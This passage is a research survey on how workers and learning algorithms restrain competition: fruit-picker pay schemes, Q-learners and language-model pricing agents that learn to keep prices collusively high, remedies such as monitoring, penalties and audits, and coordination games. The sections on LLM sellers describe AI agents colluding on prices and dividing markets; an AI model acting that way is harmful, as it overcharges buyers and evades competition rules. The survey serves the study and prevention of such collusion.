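As with the later team schemes, the whole farm switched at once, so anything else that changed around then could have contributed to the result. Bandiera and colleagues adjusted for workers' experience, the stage of each field's life and a trend over the season, and checked that weather and the number of supervisors did not explain the result. They also looked for a jump in output where pay had not changed. Workers who arrived after the switch showed no jump after 19 days of picking, which was the main group's average experience when its pay changed. A similar test on fields also found no significant jump, but it was too imprecise to rule out one nearly as large as the main effect.

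The timing of the switch is another problem. The 2004 paper reports that managers changed the scheme because they thought productivity was too low, while the 2011 review presents the change as an experiment whose timing was set externally. If managers had reacted to an unusually bad spell, output might have recovered anyway. But output was not significantly lower in the week before the switch, and leaving out the last ten days of relative pay made the estimated effect larger.

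The threat of dismissal may also have contributed. The farm topped up the pay of anyone who earned less than the minimum wage, but made clear that it would fire workwho repeatedly needed the top-up. Under relative pay, a worker who kept up with the group was safe even if the whole group was slow. After the switch, a worker who kept picking at the old average speed would have earned only about 63% as much, which could easily have been below the minimum. Selfish workers would then have had a new reason to speed up. But this does not explain the effect of friends, and it implies that productivity should have risen on the crop where workers could not see each other.

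A control group would have helped with some of these problems but could have created others. In an orchard experiment that Bandiera and colleagues describe, piece rates raised productivity by 23% at a site where all workers switched together. At another site, where some workers stayed on fixed wages for comparison, the estimate was 43%. The comparison workers had found out about the better scheme and were unhappy, which may have slowed them down.

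### When rivals for a fixed pool hold back

A fixed pool should raise effort among strangers who compete once, but the pickers met nearly every day for months, and many also knew one another from university. Holding other factors constant, their output declined over time under relative pay but showed no trend under piece rates. Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2006), in *The Evolution of Cooperative Norms*, found that workers held back more the longer they had been under relative pay, and also when their co-workers had more experience of it. New arrivals briefly disrupted this restraint, then joined in. None of these factors affected output under piece rates, so tiredness is an unlikely explanation. The workers seem to have learned to hold back through repeated contact, so changing the groups often might have kept their effort higher.

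Restraint should also be easier in small groups. If one of four workers speeds up from 5 kilograms per hour to 6, each of the others loses 4.8% of their pay, compared with 0.5% in a group of 40. Workers in the smaller group are therefore more likely to notice and have more reason to retaliate. On the farm, however, the number of co-workers had no significant direct effect on output, and workers still held back in fields of about 40 people. A few neighbours who can see how fast a worker picks may matter more than the size of the group.

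Rivals must also gain something by holding back. Since total pay was fixed, the pickers' only gain from a slower pace was easier work. If picking faster had taken no extra effort, they would have had no reason to restrain one another.

When pay rises with the group's output, workers no longer have the same reason to hold back, and their concern for one another may lead them to work harder. Chicago Booth reports an estimate by Bandiera and colleagues that such a scheme would have raised average effort 30% above that under piece rates. The estimate assumes that workers would give as much weight to their co-workers' pay as they had under relative pay. If they did so mainly because they feared disapproval, the gain would depend on whether they could still see one another work.

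## Pricing algorithms that learn not to compete

If all the fruit pickers slowed down, they could earn the same pay for less work. Sellers who share a market are in a similar position. Charging a low price costs a seller money, benefits the buyer and draws customers from rivals, so the sellers all gain if they stop undercutting one another. Economists have run many experiments in which learning programs set the prices, and these show how the programs can learn not to undercut one another without being told to.

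Most of the experiments use the same simulated market. Two sellers offer slightly different products that each cost 1 to make, and every customer buys one of them or nothing. Seller 1's share of the customers is

e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. A lower price therefore wins customers gradually, not all at once. With 100 potential customers, the profits are as follows.

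| Prices | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit | Customers who buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 | 94 |
| Both charge 1.93 | 33.7 | 33.7 | 73 |
| Seller 1 charges 1.66, seller 2 charges 1.93 | 41.2 | 20.1 | 84 |

The competitive price, 1.47, is the equilibrium of a single round. A monopolist who owned both products would charge 1.93. If both sellers charge 1.93, either one can gain 7.4 in that round by cutting its price to 1.66. If the rival then charges the competitive price forever, the seller that cut its price earns 11.4 less in every later round. High prices can therefore last if each seller values the next round at least 40% as much as the current one.

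The analogy with effort is imperfect. The pickers gained only an easier day, whereas the sellers' total profit rises by half when they stop competing. A price cut moves money from seller to buyer, while extra effort uses up time or computation. Rivals can also see a price cut at once but may not notice a change in quality for a long time, so extra effort is harder to retaliate against. The sellers in these experiments could not choose quality, so the results are evidence about how learners come to restrain competition, not about how good their work would be.

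### How Q-learners keep prices high

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had Q-learners set prices in this market. In the basic version, each of two sellers could choose among 15 prices and remembered both sellers' prices from the previous round. There are 225 such pairs of prices, so each learner kept 3,375 estimates, one for every price it could charge after every pair. After each round, it moved the relevant estimate towards

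profit in this round + δ × (the highest estimate for the situation that follows),

where δ is the value of the next round relative to this one.

Because of the second term, the prospect of a price war can deter a price cut. Suppose δ is 0.95 and a cut leads to competitive prices permanently. Keeping the high price is worth 33.7 in every round, or about 675 in total after discounting. Cutting the price is worth 41.2 now plus 0.95 × 446 later, or about 465 in total. A learner that has been through a few price wars can learn this difference from its own profits, without an explicit plan to threaten its rival.

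Researchers usually report profits on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) reports that Calvano's learners typically reached about 0.7, which would be about 30 per seller in the example above. The learners also reached high prices when the sellers had different costs or faced different demand, and when there were more sellers.

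To find out what sustained these prices, Calvano and colleagues forced one trained learner to cut its price and recorded how the other responded. The rival cut its own price for a while, which is the retaliation needed for mutual restraint. Both then gradually returned to high prices.

However, a seller who cares only about the current round would also respond to a price cut. Its best reply is 1.66 when the rival charges 1.93, but 1.47 when the rival charges 1.47. Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, corrected for this by calculating how such a seller would have responded to the same sequence of prices. In most of their conditions, ordinary competition accounted for a third to a half of the apparent punishment when the rival could detect the cut. In one condition, the response expected from ordinary competition was larger than the apparent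 punishment. An experimenter who forces one agent in a team to work harder should make a similar correction, because the others may change their effort for reasons other than retaliation.

### High prices without punishment

Pricing algorithms can also learn to charge high prices without any threat of retaliation to sustain them. *The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026) studies bandit algorithms, which learn only from their own rewards and have no information that a rival exists. In its model, two sellers each choose a high or a low price. Each earns β if both choose high, and a smaller amount γ if both choose low. If they choose differently, the seller with the low price earns 1 and the other earns nothing.

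Suppose β is 0.6, γ is 0.3, and a learner's rival happens to choose the same price as the learner in a fraction m of rounds, whichever price the learner tries. The high price then earns 0.6m on average, while the low price earns 0.3m + (1 − m). If m is above about 0.77, the high price has the higher average. Cutting the price would earn more in any single round, but the learner records a lower average for the low price because its rival usually cuts at the same time.

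Whether the learners keep making the same choices depends on how random they are. Douglas and colleagues prove that two identical learners with no randomness always end up at the high price. The upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, which gives a bonus to actions it has rarely tried, is one such learner. Learners whose randomness fades over time sometimes end up at the high price, but a broad class of learners that never stop exploring at random does not in the long run.

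Meeting the same rival every time can also keep learners in step. Arslan and colleagues had four Q-learners either stay in fixed pairs or change partners at random, on average every 50 rounds. Each learner was attached to a small language model that had almost no influence on its prices. Fixed partners raised the profit index by 0.27 on average over 8,000 rounds of training, and all 20 paired comparisons went in the same direction. A follow-up without the language model ran for a million rounds, with these average results at the end:

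| Rival's last price | Profit index with a fixed partner | Profit index with changing partners |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Hidden | 0.65 | 0.06 |

Learners that could see their rivals' prices eventually reached high prices, even with changing partners. Fixed pairs kept prices high even when they could not see each other's prices and so could not retaliate against a cut. In the shorter runs, when one seller in such a pair was forced to cut its price, the cut was immediately profitable about 80% of the time, and the other seller did not respond. These high prices are not an equilibrium, since either seller could gain by cutting, but the learners had failed to discover this.

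These hidden-price pairs are therefore closer to credit-assignment failure than to mutual restraint. Preventing retaliation would not help them, but more varied partners did. Having a single rival seems to matter more than having a long relationship. In a version with simple Q-learners, one permanent partner raised the index by 0.23 compared with changing partners, but about three permanent partners raised it by only 0.05, with a wide margin of error. The fruit pickers apparently stopped holding back when they could not see one another, but hiding rivals' actions may not be enough for programs.

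Real punishment still seems to explain some of the high prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, a reply to research on a different kind of Q-learner, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reaffirm that pricing algorithms learn genuinely collusive strategies if they explore at random and update only their estimate for the price they have just tried. Two markets with the same high prices can need different remedies, depending on whether the collusion is genuine.

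### Why the learning rule matters

Nisan and Zerah identify a large class of learners that cannot keep prices high. They call a learner domination-avoiding if it almost never chooses an action that would have earned less than one particular alternative in nearly every past round. Their theorem covers two such learners in the market above, choosing from a finite list of prices that extends above and below the competitive price. In the long run, both learners set prices within two steps of the competitive price in almost every round, where a step is the largest gap between neighbouring prices on the list.

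The proof rules out bad prices one after another. If neither seller charges more than 1.93, a price of 1.66 earns more than any higher price, whatever the rival does, so both sellers learn to stay at or below 1.66. Once they do, 1.55 earns more than any higher price, then 1.51 does, and so on down to about 1.47. The proof rules out very low prices in the same way, starting from the lowest.

Many standard methods belong to this class, including ones that favour the actions with the best average past results. A learner can also keep separate records for different recent histories and still belong to it, so memory alone does not make collusion possible. Q-learning falls outside the class because it can forgo a higher profit now to avoid a price war later. Two UCB learners stuck at a high price also fall outside it. A low price would have earned more in every round, but they observe only the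 rewards of the prices they charged.

The weaker requirement of no external regret does not rule out high prices. A learner meets it if, in the long run, it earns at least as much as it would have by always charging the best single price. Nisan and Zerah construct a pattern in which two such learners keep prices as high as one likes. Both usually charge a high price and occasionally charge a far higher one together, and no fixed price would have earned either of them more. This example assumes that every customer must buy from one of the two sellers.

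Simulations mostly agree with the theory. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) simulated a harsher market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. They paired seven standard learners in all 28 combinations, including each learner with a copy of itself, and ran each pair for ten million rounds. Of the 21 pairs without UCB, 20 ended at competitive prices. When UCB was paired with a copy of itself, prices stayed near the maximum. Competition could be slow to emerge, typically taking about 600,000 rounds for pairs that learned only from their own profits.

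A learner that looks ahead may still not find a collusive strategy. Arslan and colleagues trained policy-gradient learners in a simplified version of their market, and the learners did not collude in any of 265 final tests, even when they could see all the information they needed. Q-learners using the same table of situations and prices did collude. A language model trained by policy gradient alone in the main market also did not collude in any of 48 tests.

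They then started some policy-gradient learners with a collusive strategy already in place. Learners that chose their prices almost deterministically kept the strategy in all 80 tests, while those that chose more randomly lost it in all five runs. This is likely because retaliation lowers a learner's profit immediately and raises it only after the rival has learned to avoid provoking it. Training would therefore discourage small steps towards retaliation, but a learner that already faces a credible threat of it has a reason to keep its price high. Training was limited in these experiments, so they do not prove that policy gradient can never discover collusion.

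The difference between finding a strategy and keeping it also matters when interpreting a theorem from *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024). Q-learners that start close enough to a suitable collusive equilibrium will stay there with high probability, provided that they have a long enough memory of past rounds, give enough weight to future rewards and update their estimates in small steps. Any seller that departs from the equilibrium must also be strictly worse off for doing so. The theorem does not establish that learners that start elsewhere will reach such an equilibrium.

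### Learners that favour the worst-off seller

Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, give conditions under which learners do reach collusion. Their learning rule works as follows:

1. Each player has a belief about how its rivals respond to recent events, and plays an almost optimal reply, taking future rewards into account.
2. After many rounds with everyone's strategy fixed, the player may run a statistical test of its belief against what it observed.
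3. If the belief fails the test, the player draws a new one at random.
4. If the belief passes, the player usually keeps it but sometimes draws a new one anyway. The more it expects to earn, the less often it does so.

In the simplest version, a player with an expected payoff V has probability ξ^V of abandoning a belief that passed the test, where ξ is a small number. Suppose ξ is 0.01 and two players have two possible equilibria, one with payoffs of 3 and 1 and the other with payoffs of 2 each. The player who expects 1 abandons its belief 1% of the time, while a player who expects 2 does so 0.01% of the time. The unequal equilibrium therefore breaks down about 50 times as often, although the total payoff is the same. As ξ shrinks towards zero, the players spend almost all their time in approximate equilibria that make the lowest payoff as high as possible.

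The result assumes that there are finitely many actions and situations and that players can reach every situation. A small change in one player's strategy must have only a small effect on another player's payoff. Observations must contain enough information to distinguish different strategies, and errors in the tests must be much rarer than exploration. It must also always be possible for a player to adopt a belief and, by acting on it, make every player's belief fail the test.

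Wang and Wu apply the theorem to sellers that choose quantities instead of prices, where a larger total output lowers the price for everyone. They assume that some combination of outputs gives every firm more profit than the competitive equilibrium does. If the firms are patient enough, remember enough rounds and observe output accurately enough, the learning rule can be set so that collusion is inevitable in the long run. Every firm then earns more than the least profitable firm would under competition. If the firms also have identical costs and the best joint plan treats them equally, profits can come as close to the monopoly level as desired.

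In the proof, firms restrict their output until one appears to deviate, then all produce competitively for a fixed number of rounds as punishment. For very patient firms, this works if the total loss during the punishment exceeds the largest gain from deviating once. In the price example above, a firm gains 7.4 from a cut and each round of punishment costs it 11.4, so one round would be enough. Under this learning rule, a longer memory never lowers the worst-off firm's expected profit, since a strategy can always ignore the extra information.

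The word "inevitable" applies only to this unusual learning rule. The firms need a model of the market, and they must all hold their strategies fixed during the same periods and restart the game together. The number of possible histories also grows quickly with memory. Two firms with 15 possible outputs each can produce 225 outcomes in one round and more than 11 million histories over three. Real pricing programs might never get close to the long run the theorem describes.

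Wang and Wu's theorem is consistent with Nisan and Zerah's because the two apply to different kinds of learners. Wang and Wu's players can give up an immediate gain when they expect that taking it would cause retaliation, while domination-avoiding learners cannot keep doing so. The policy-gradient learners that failed to collude had no explicit beliefs about their rivals to test and trained for a limited time. In a team, favouring the worst-off member could help by leading the agents to a high-effort equilibrium, if that equilibrium is better for all of them.

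### Language models as sellers

Language models can reach high prices without thousands of rounds of training. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes an experiment by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer in which pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Both versions of the instructions told each agent to maximise its user's long-run profit. One version included a warning against actions that would undermine profitability, and the other included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level under both versions, but the profitability warning led to much higher prices. Adding a concern about price wars to an agent's notes raised its prices further, which is some evidence that this reasoning affected its choices.

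Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices were lower, but they differed between the instructions in the same way. With the warning about profitability, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, compared with 29% with the reminder about lower prices.

Prices also depend on what the agents can see. Bichler and colleagues tested language-model agents that chose a price every round after reading a full list of their own and their rival's recent prices. These agents kept prices high even when the cheapest seller got every customer. Other agents saw only summaries of their own results and revised their pricing plans every 25 or 50 rounds, and their prices fell close to cost. In the market with gradual demand, hiding the rival's price and summarising the history had the largest effects, while asking for a probability distribution instead of a single price had little effect. Each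 version was run only five times and the results varied, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

The agents' notes fit this pattern. Agents that saw the full history and their rival's prices discussed the rival in at least 96% of their notes, compared with at most 6% for agents that saw only summaries of their own results. The notes may not show the real reasons for the agents' choices, but agents that know little about a rival have less chance to plan around its reactions.

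A language model can also lead a simpler program to high prices. Bichler and colleagues paired one with a rule that raised its price one step after a sale and lowered it one step otherwise. The model soon began to match the rule's price. Since equal prices split the customers, the rule always made a sale and kept raising its price, and both sellers reached the maximum by round 21.

Sellers could have good reasons to adopt language models even if collusion never develops. Against four standard learners, language models that saw only summaries earned 71% to 72% of the combined profit over 2,000 rounds, mainly by undercutting rivals that were still learning. This advantage mostly disappeared against learners that used the rival's price to calculate what every other price would have earned. One such learner earned 71% of the combined profit against a language model that saw the full history.

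Different models can behave differently in the same market. Arslan and colleagues found that two Qwen2.5 models charged higher prices with a fixed partner when the instructions left out the rival's price. Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B charged high prices with or without a fixed partner. Language models can also avoid competition in ways other than price. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier work in which language-model firms with persistent memory divided several products between them, so each specialised and faced less competition.

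### Remedies and how well they work

Pricing algorithms are already an issue for regulators. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) cites evidence that profit margins rose in German petrol markets with two stations when both adopted algorithmic pricing. It also mentions a 2024 lawsuit in which the US Department of Justice alleged that RealPage's software had helped landlords coordinate rent increases.

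Garra tested three remedies on DeepSeek-V3.1, with seven runs for each version of the instructions. The table gives average prices on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

| Remedy | Instructions warning against lower profitability | Instructions mentioning that lower prices sell more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Warning that someone is monitoring the market | 0.24 | −0.04 |
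| Financial penalty for sustained high prices | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| Third seller with random prices | −0.37 | −0.57 |

The penalty in each round was the estimated chance of detection multiplied by the seller's accumulated overcharges. The agents received only their reduced profits, not the formula, yet prices fell almost to the competitive level. A regulator would need a rough estimate of that level, which is much harder to get in a real market. Adding a third seller had the largest effect, but it also added ordinary competition, so the experiment does not show how much of the fall in prices came from disrupting coordination. The exact ranking of the remedies is also uncertain because there were so few runs.

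Sivachandran and Paleja instead change the learning rule to discourage retaliation. They compare the prices a seller chooses after its rival cuts its price with those it chooses otherwise, and reduce the seller's reward in proportion to the difference between the two distributions. A seller that always charges the same price receives no penalty, while one that always charges 1.93 after cooperation and 1.47 after a cut receives the maximum. For two sellers, they prove that a strong enough penalty removes every stable learning outcome that depends on threats of punishment. The method also substantially reduced collusion among Q-learners in their experiments.

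This remedy would not address the high prices that Arslan and colleagues found when rivals could not see each other's prices, because those learners never retaliated. It could also penalise ordinary competition, because a seller that lowers its price in response to a rival's cut may just be making its best short-term choice. And a firm would have little reason to install a penalty that lowers its own profits unless required to.

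An auditor could instead check whether a seller is passing up profitable price cuts. Arslan and colleagues found that this check would flag most of the high prices that did not depend on retaliation, which a test for retaliation alone would miss. The check would be less useful where sellers do retaliate, because a price cut that is profitable today may then reduce the seller's total profit over several rounds.

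A platform that decides which sellers meet could change the pairings and hide rivals' prices. In the million-round experiment, profits came close to the competitive level only when both were done. Changing the pairings had little effect while prices were visible, and hiding prices while the pairs stayed fixed left profits well above the competitive level. This approach would be hard to use in a market where the same few firms always compete, or where buyers need to see prices and rivals can see them too.

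## Games in which the weakest effort sets everyone's pay

Low effort can also persist when all the agents would earn more by working harder together and none could then gain by reducing its effort, unlike a seller who helps keep prices high but could gain for one round by undercutting its rivals. The simplest example is the minimum-effort game, also called the weakest-link game. Everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, and each agent has an amount deducted for its own effort. An airport ground crew plays this kind of game, because the plane can't leave until the slowest member has finished.

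If n agents choose efforts e₁ to eₙ, agent i earns

a × min(e₁, …, eₙ) − b × eᵢ + c,

where a is greater than b. Suppose everyone chooses the same effort. An agent that raises its effort alone loses b per unit and gains nothing, because the minimum stays where it was. An agent that lowers its effort alone saves b per unit but loses a, because it has become the minimum. Every common level of effort is therefore an equilibrium, and all the agents prefer the highest one. This is the difference from an equal split, where a worker gains by slackening while the others work hard. A group stuck at low effort in a minimum-effort game has failed to coordinate, and its members have no conflict of interest.

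### Large groups and pairs

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty*, ran this game with undergraduates at Texas A&M University. Each student chose an effort from 1 to 7. The values were a = 20 cents, b = 10 cents and c = 60 cents, which give these payoffs for three of the seven levels:

| Own effort | Group minimum 7 | Group minimum 4 | Group minimum 1 |
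|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| 4 | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | $0.70 |

Groups of 14 to 16 students played ten rounds without talking to one another, and normally learned only the group's lowest effort after each round. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, reports that their efforts varied widely at first and then fell quickly. By the tenth round, 72% of the students were choosing an effort of 1, and it was the most common choice in every group. They then earned at most 70 cents a round, when they could all have earned $1.30.

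The experimenters next made effort free for some of these groups. An effort of 7 could then never lose a student money, and 84% chose it immediately. By the fifth round 96% had done so, which suggests that the students understood the payoffs. But when the cost returned, effort fell again, and 84% of the students dropped to an effort of 1 within five rounds.

This relapse complicates the test for coordination failure that consists of raising all the agents to high effort and letting them choose again. These groups would have failed it, even though no member could gain by cutting effort while the rest worked hard. In a large group, it is safer to hold the others' effort high and check what one agent gains by cutting its own. A free rider gains, whereas a student in this game would have lost 10 cents for each step down.

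Playing in pairs did get students out of the low equilibrium. After the second collapse, some of them played the same game with one partner at a time. Among those who kept the same partner, 90% reached an effort of 7 within seven rounds. When partners changed every round, effort drifted without a clear trend. Keeping the same partner probably helped because a student could give up some money in one round to encourage the other to work harder in the next. Crawford sees signs of such long-term thinking only in the fixed pairs.

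Changing how the group's result depends on its members' efforts can also prevent a collapse. In a later experiment by the same researchers, pay depended on the group's median effort, with a penalty for being far from it. When everyone chose the same effort, the payoffs were the same as before. Groups of nine almost always settled on their first-round median within five or ten rounds, and did not fall to the lowest effort. One member's low effort can barely change the median, even when it greatly lowers the minimum. The median rule also kept groups that had started low from improving, so a good start mattered more.

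### Why small mistakes favour low effort

Suppose high effort costs an agent 1 and brings it 2 if all the others also make high effort, but nothing otherwise. Low effort costs and brings nothing. Each of the other agents intends to make high effort but slips 5% of the time, independently of the rest. In a group of n, high effort then earns

2 × 0.95^(n−1) − 1

on average, so it pays only if 0.95^(n−1) exceeds one half. With 14 agents the figure is 0.513, and high effort is just worthwhile. With 15 it is 0.488, and each agent does better by making low effort, even though all the others are trying to work hard.

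The students faced the same odds, since each step up cost 10 cents and brought 20 if everyone else went at least as high. In a pair, a step up was worthwhile if the student thought the partner more likely than not to match it. In a group of 15, the student had to be about 95% sure of each of the other 14. A group can tolerate more mistakes when effort costs less. If high effort cost 0.2 instead of 1, it would be worthwhile in groups of up to 45.

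Learning programs make such slips on purpose, because they have to try different actions to find out what each one earns. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, point out that if each of n agents explores with probability ε, at least one explores with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^n. With 15 agents and an exploration rate of 5%, that probability is 54%. But if an exploring agent picks high or low effort with equal chance, the same rate produces slips only 2.5% of the time, and high effort is the better choice in groups of up to 28.

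Learners usually explore much more than this at first. If they all start by choosing randomly between high and low effort, high effort does worse on average than low effort in any group of three or more. They may therefore learn to choose low effort before their exploration fades, and by then none of them gains by switching to high effort alone.

Policy-gradient learners that choose effort on a continuous scale are more fragile still. Suppose all n agents aim for the same effort, and independent noise of the same size moves each one slightly above or below it. Aiming higher raises the group's minimum only when that agent happens to be the lowest, which is the case 1/n of the time. The slope of its average payoff is therefore

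a/n − b.

With the students' payoffs, this is zero for two agents and negative for three or more, however small the noise. The reward for raising the minimum would have to exceed n times the cost of effort for the group's effort to rise. An equal split also gives a factor of 1/n, but here the factor comes entirely from the noise. Effort declines even if each agent measures its average payoff perfectly, so the decline is not a credit-assignment failure.

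### The climbing game

Two agents are enough for exploration to lead to a poor result if a failed attempt to cooperate is costly. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, showed this with the climbing game, in which both agents always receive the same reward:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C | Agent 1's average if agent 2 plays at random |
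|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| Agent 1 plays B | −30 | 7 | 0 | −7.7 |
| Agent 1 plays C | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3.7 |

Both agents do best if they both play A. But while agent 2 is still choosing at random, A looks terrible to agent 1 and C looks good. Agent 2 has the same problem, with averages of −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7.

The Q-learners in Claus and Boutilier's experiment therefore began by playing C together, for a reward of 5. While agent 1 kept playing C, agent 2 discovered that B raised the reward to 6. Agent 1 then switched to B as well, which raised it to 7, and they stayed there. To reach 11, both would have had to switch to A at the same time, because if only one had switched, the reward would have been −30. Claus and Boutilier prove that such learners almost surely reach an equilibrium if their exploration fades in a suitable way, but it may not be the best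 one.

Learners that could see their partner's actions did little better than learners that ignored the partner. They kept a separate estimate for every pair of actions, so they could learn that playing A together was best, but they still judged A by how often their partner had played it. The result is therefore hard to attribute to poor credit assignment, because an agent can know exactly what each pair of actions earns and still have good reason to avoid A.

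Researchers call this problem relative overgeneralisation, and it still affects recent methods. In *Action-Graph Policies* (2026), every comparison method became much less successful once the game penalised badly matched actions. The paper's own method, which lets each agent's choice depend on the others' possible actions, kept working, but without the links between agents it failed in the same way as the others.

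The good outcome in the climbing game is stable once the agents reach it. Suppose agent 2 normally plays A but picks one of the three actions at random 20% of the time. Agent 1 then averages about 7.5 from A and only 0.7 from C, so A remains the better choice. The problem is heavy exploration at the start, so a developer could start the agents from a policy that already cooperates and keep exploration low from then on. This would be less reliable in a minimum-effort game with many agents, because even a little exploration can make high effort unprofitable.

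### Methods that select the better equilibrium

A natural remedy is optimism, in which an agent assumes that a bad result was its partner's mistake. The most extreme version, distributed Q-learning, never lowers its estimate of an action. It rates A at 11 as soon as both agents have tried A together once, and ignores every −30. Hysteretic Q-learning lowers its estimates after bad results, but more slowly than it raises them after good ones. Recursive FMQ mixes an action's average and best rewards, and gives the best reward more weight if it comes up often.

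Matignon and colleagues compared these methods on the climbing game and on versions with random rewards. They ran each combination 500 times with the best settings they could find, and recorded how often the agents learned to play A together:

| Method | Fixed rewards | One reward random | All rewards random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 16% | not tested | not tested |
| Distributed Q-learning | 100% | 7% | not tested |
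| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Recursive FMQ | 100% | 100% | 58% |

Optimism works well when the partner is the only source of variation. When rewards are random, an optimistic learner overrates actions that happened to get lucky. If playing B together gave a reward of 14 half the time and nothing otherwise, it would still average 7, but distributed Q-learning would value it at 14 and choose it over A. Recursive FMQ handles random rewards best, but it works only in games with a single situation, so it doesn't extend to tasks like cleaning the river.

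Optimistic agents, which rate each action by its best possible result, can also fail to coordinate. In Claus and Boutilier's penalty game, two pairs of actions are equally good, but the agents are penalized if they choose actions from different pairs. One agent may aim for one pair while its partner aims for the other. In a small experiment, agents solved this problem by weighting each action's best result by how likely the partner was to match it.

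Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2022), in *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use the fact that in some games all agents agree on which outcome is best. In their example, a stag hunt, each agent gets 4 if both choose the risky action. An agent that chooses the risky action alone gets 0, while one that chooses the safe action gets 3 if its partner chooses the risky action and 2 if it doesn't. Against a partner that chooses at random, the risky action averages 2 and the safe one 2.5, so an ordinary policy gradient moves towards the safe action. The partner's policy moves the same way, which makes the risky action even less attractive.

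Pareto Actor-Critic replaces these averages. During training, a neural network called the critic estimates the value of every combination of actions. Each agent then updates its policy as if the others would respond to its action with the actions that are best for it. The stag hunt values become 4 for the risky action and 3 for the safe one, whatever the partner is currently doing, so both agents learn to take the risk. After training, each agent acts on its own observations without the critic.

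Pareto Actor-Critic found the best equilibrium in all 21 distinct two-by-two games of this kind, and in the climbing game with both two and three agents. MAPPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, converged to a worse outcome in both climbing games. Christianos and colleagues also tested a foraging task in which two agents had to collect food together, with a reward of 1 for success and −0.6 for a failed attempt. Only Pareto Actor-Critic and a variant of it received rewards clearly above zero. In another task, where two agents had to push a boulder together, Pareto Actor-Critic received negative rewards for the first half of training before overtaking the other methods, so a developer who judged it on early results might have abandoned it.

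The main limitation is the number of agents. Ten agents with four actions each have more than a million combinations of actions in every situation. The variant avoids this by estimating values for pairs of agents, and it ran with teams of seven and nine agents. But it missed the best outcome in the three-agent climbing game, probably because that outcome depends on all three agents at once. The larger tasks did not penalize failed cooperation in the same way, so they provide little evidence about equilibrium selection in big teams.

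Other methods are less optimistic. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, average e^(βr) instead of the reward r, which gives high rewards extra weight. With β = 1 and a partner who acts at random, the risky action in the stag hunt is worth as much as a guaranteed reward of 3.3, compared with 2.6 for the safe action. In a small grid world, this method moved two agents from a safe meeting point to a better one surrounded by penalties. The advantage was much smaller when two agents had to balance a ball on a table, where the best optimistic setting scored 169.2 and ordinary Q-learning scored 167.1.

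According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), the argument for several earlier remedies of this kind is that they correct the misleading averages caused by a partner's exploration, but no convergence theorem supports them. They also address only coordination failure, so they would not stop free riding under an equal split.

### Language models in the same games

Language models that have not trained on the payoffs seem to do better than people in minimum-effort games. Kumar and colleagues tested 41 open-weight models in a game with ten players and efforts from 0 to 10. Each player's payoff was twice the lowest effort in the group minus the player's own effort. About 64% of play came close to the best outcome for the group. In similar experiments with people, average effort typically falls to 3 or 4 within five to ten rounds.

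A likely reason is that the models' choices vary less. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests this explanation for its finding that models consistently chose efficient efforts in these games. In a ten-player game with these payoffs, high effort is the better choice if each of the other nine players is at least 93% likely to choose it too. Copies of one model may well be that consistent, but a team of different models could be less predictable. Consistency didn't help in a game where the two players had to take turns getting their preferred outcome, and most models failed to do so.

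High effort in the game was associated with mixed results in real work. In Kumar and colleagues' scientific teams, models that chose one standard deviation more effort wrote reports that scored about 2 percentage points higher on accuracy, after controlling for general ability and behaviour in the other games. But the reports scored about 4 points lower on quality and 10 points lower on completeness. Choosing a high number is also easier than working carefully, and an agent that tries hard at real work can still make a mistake that spoils the result.

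Agents could also remove the uncertainty by showing one another what they will do. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) proposes that players in a weakest-link game commit to a rule instead of a fixed effort. The natural rule is to match the lowest effort among the others, so a player willing to work hard never wastes effort on a group that isn't. Matching is consistent with any common effort level, so the players still need to start from the highest one. The result is theoretical and requires commitments that the players cannot break.

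Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried a related idea in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*. They had OpenAI's o4-mini write each agent's strategy as a program, then revise one agent's program at a time after reading the other's. The agents reached the best outcome in the climbing game immediately and in the penalty game after one revision. However, the instructions also described the game, so the model may simply have picked the largest number in the table. In a foraging task where both agents had to collect each item together, results were unstable and got worse in later revisions, so Lin and colleagues kept the best pair of programs from the whole run.

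## Reinforcement learners given one team reward

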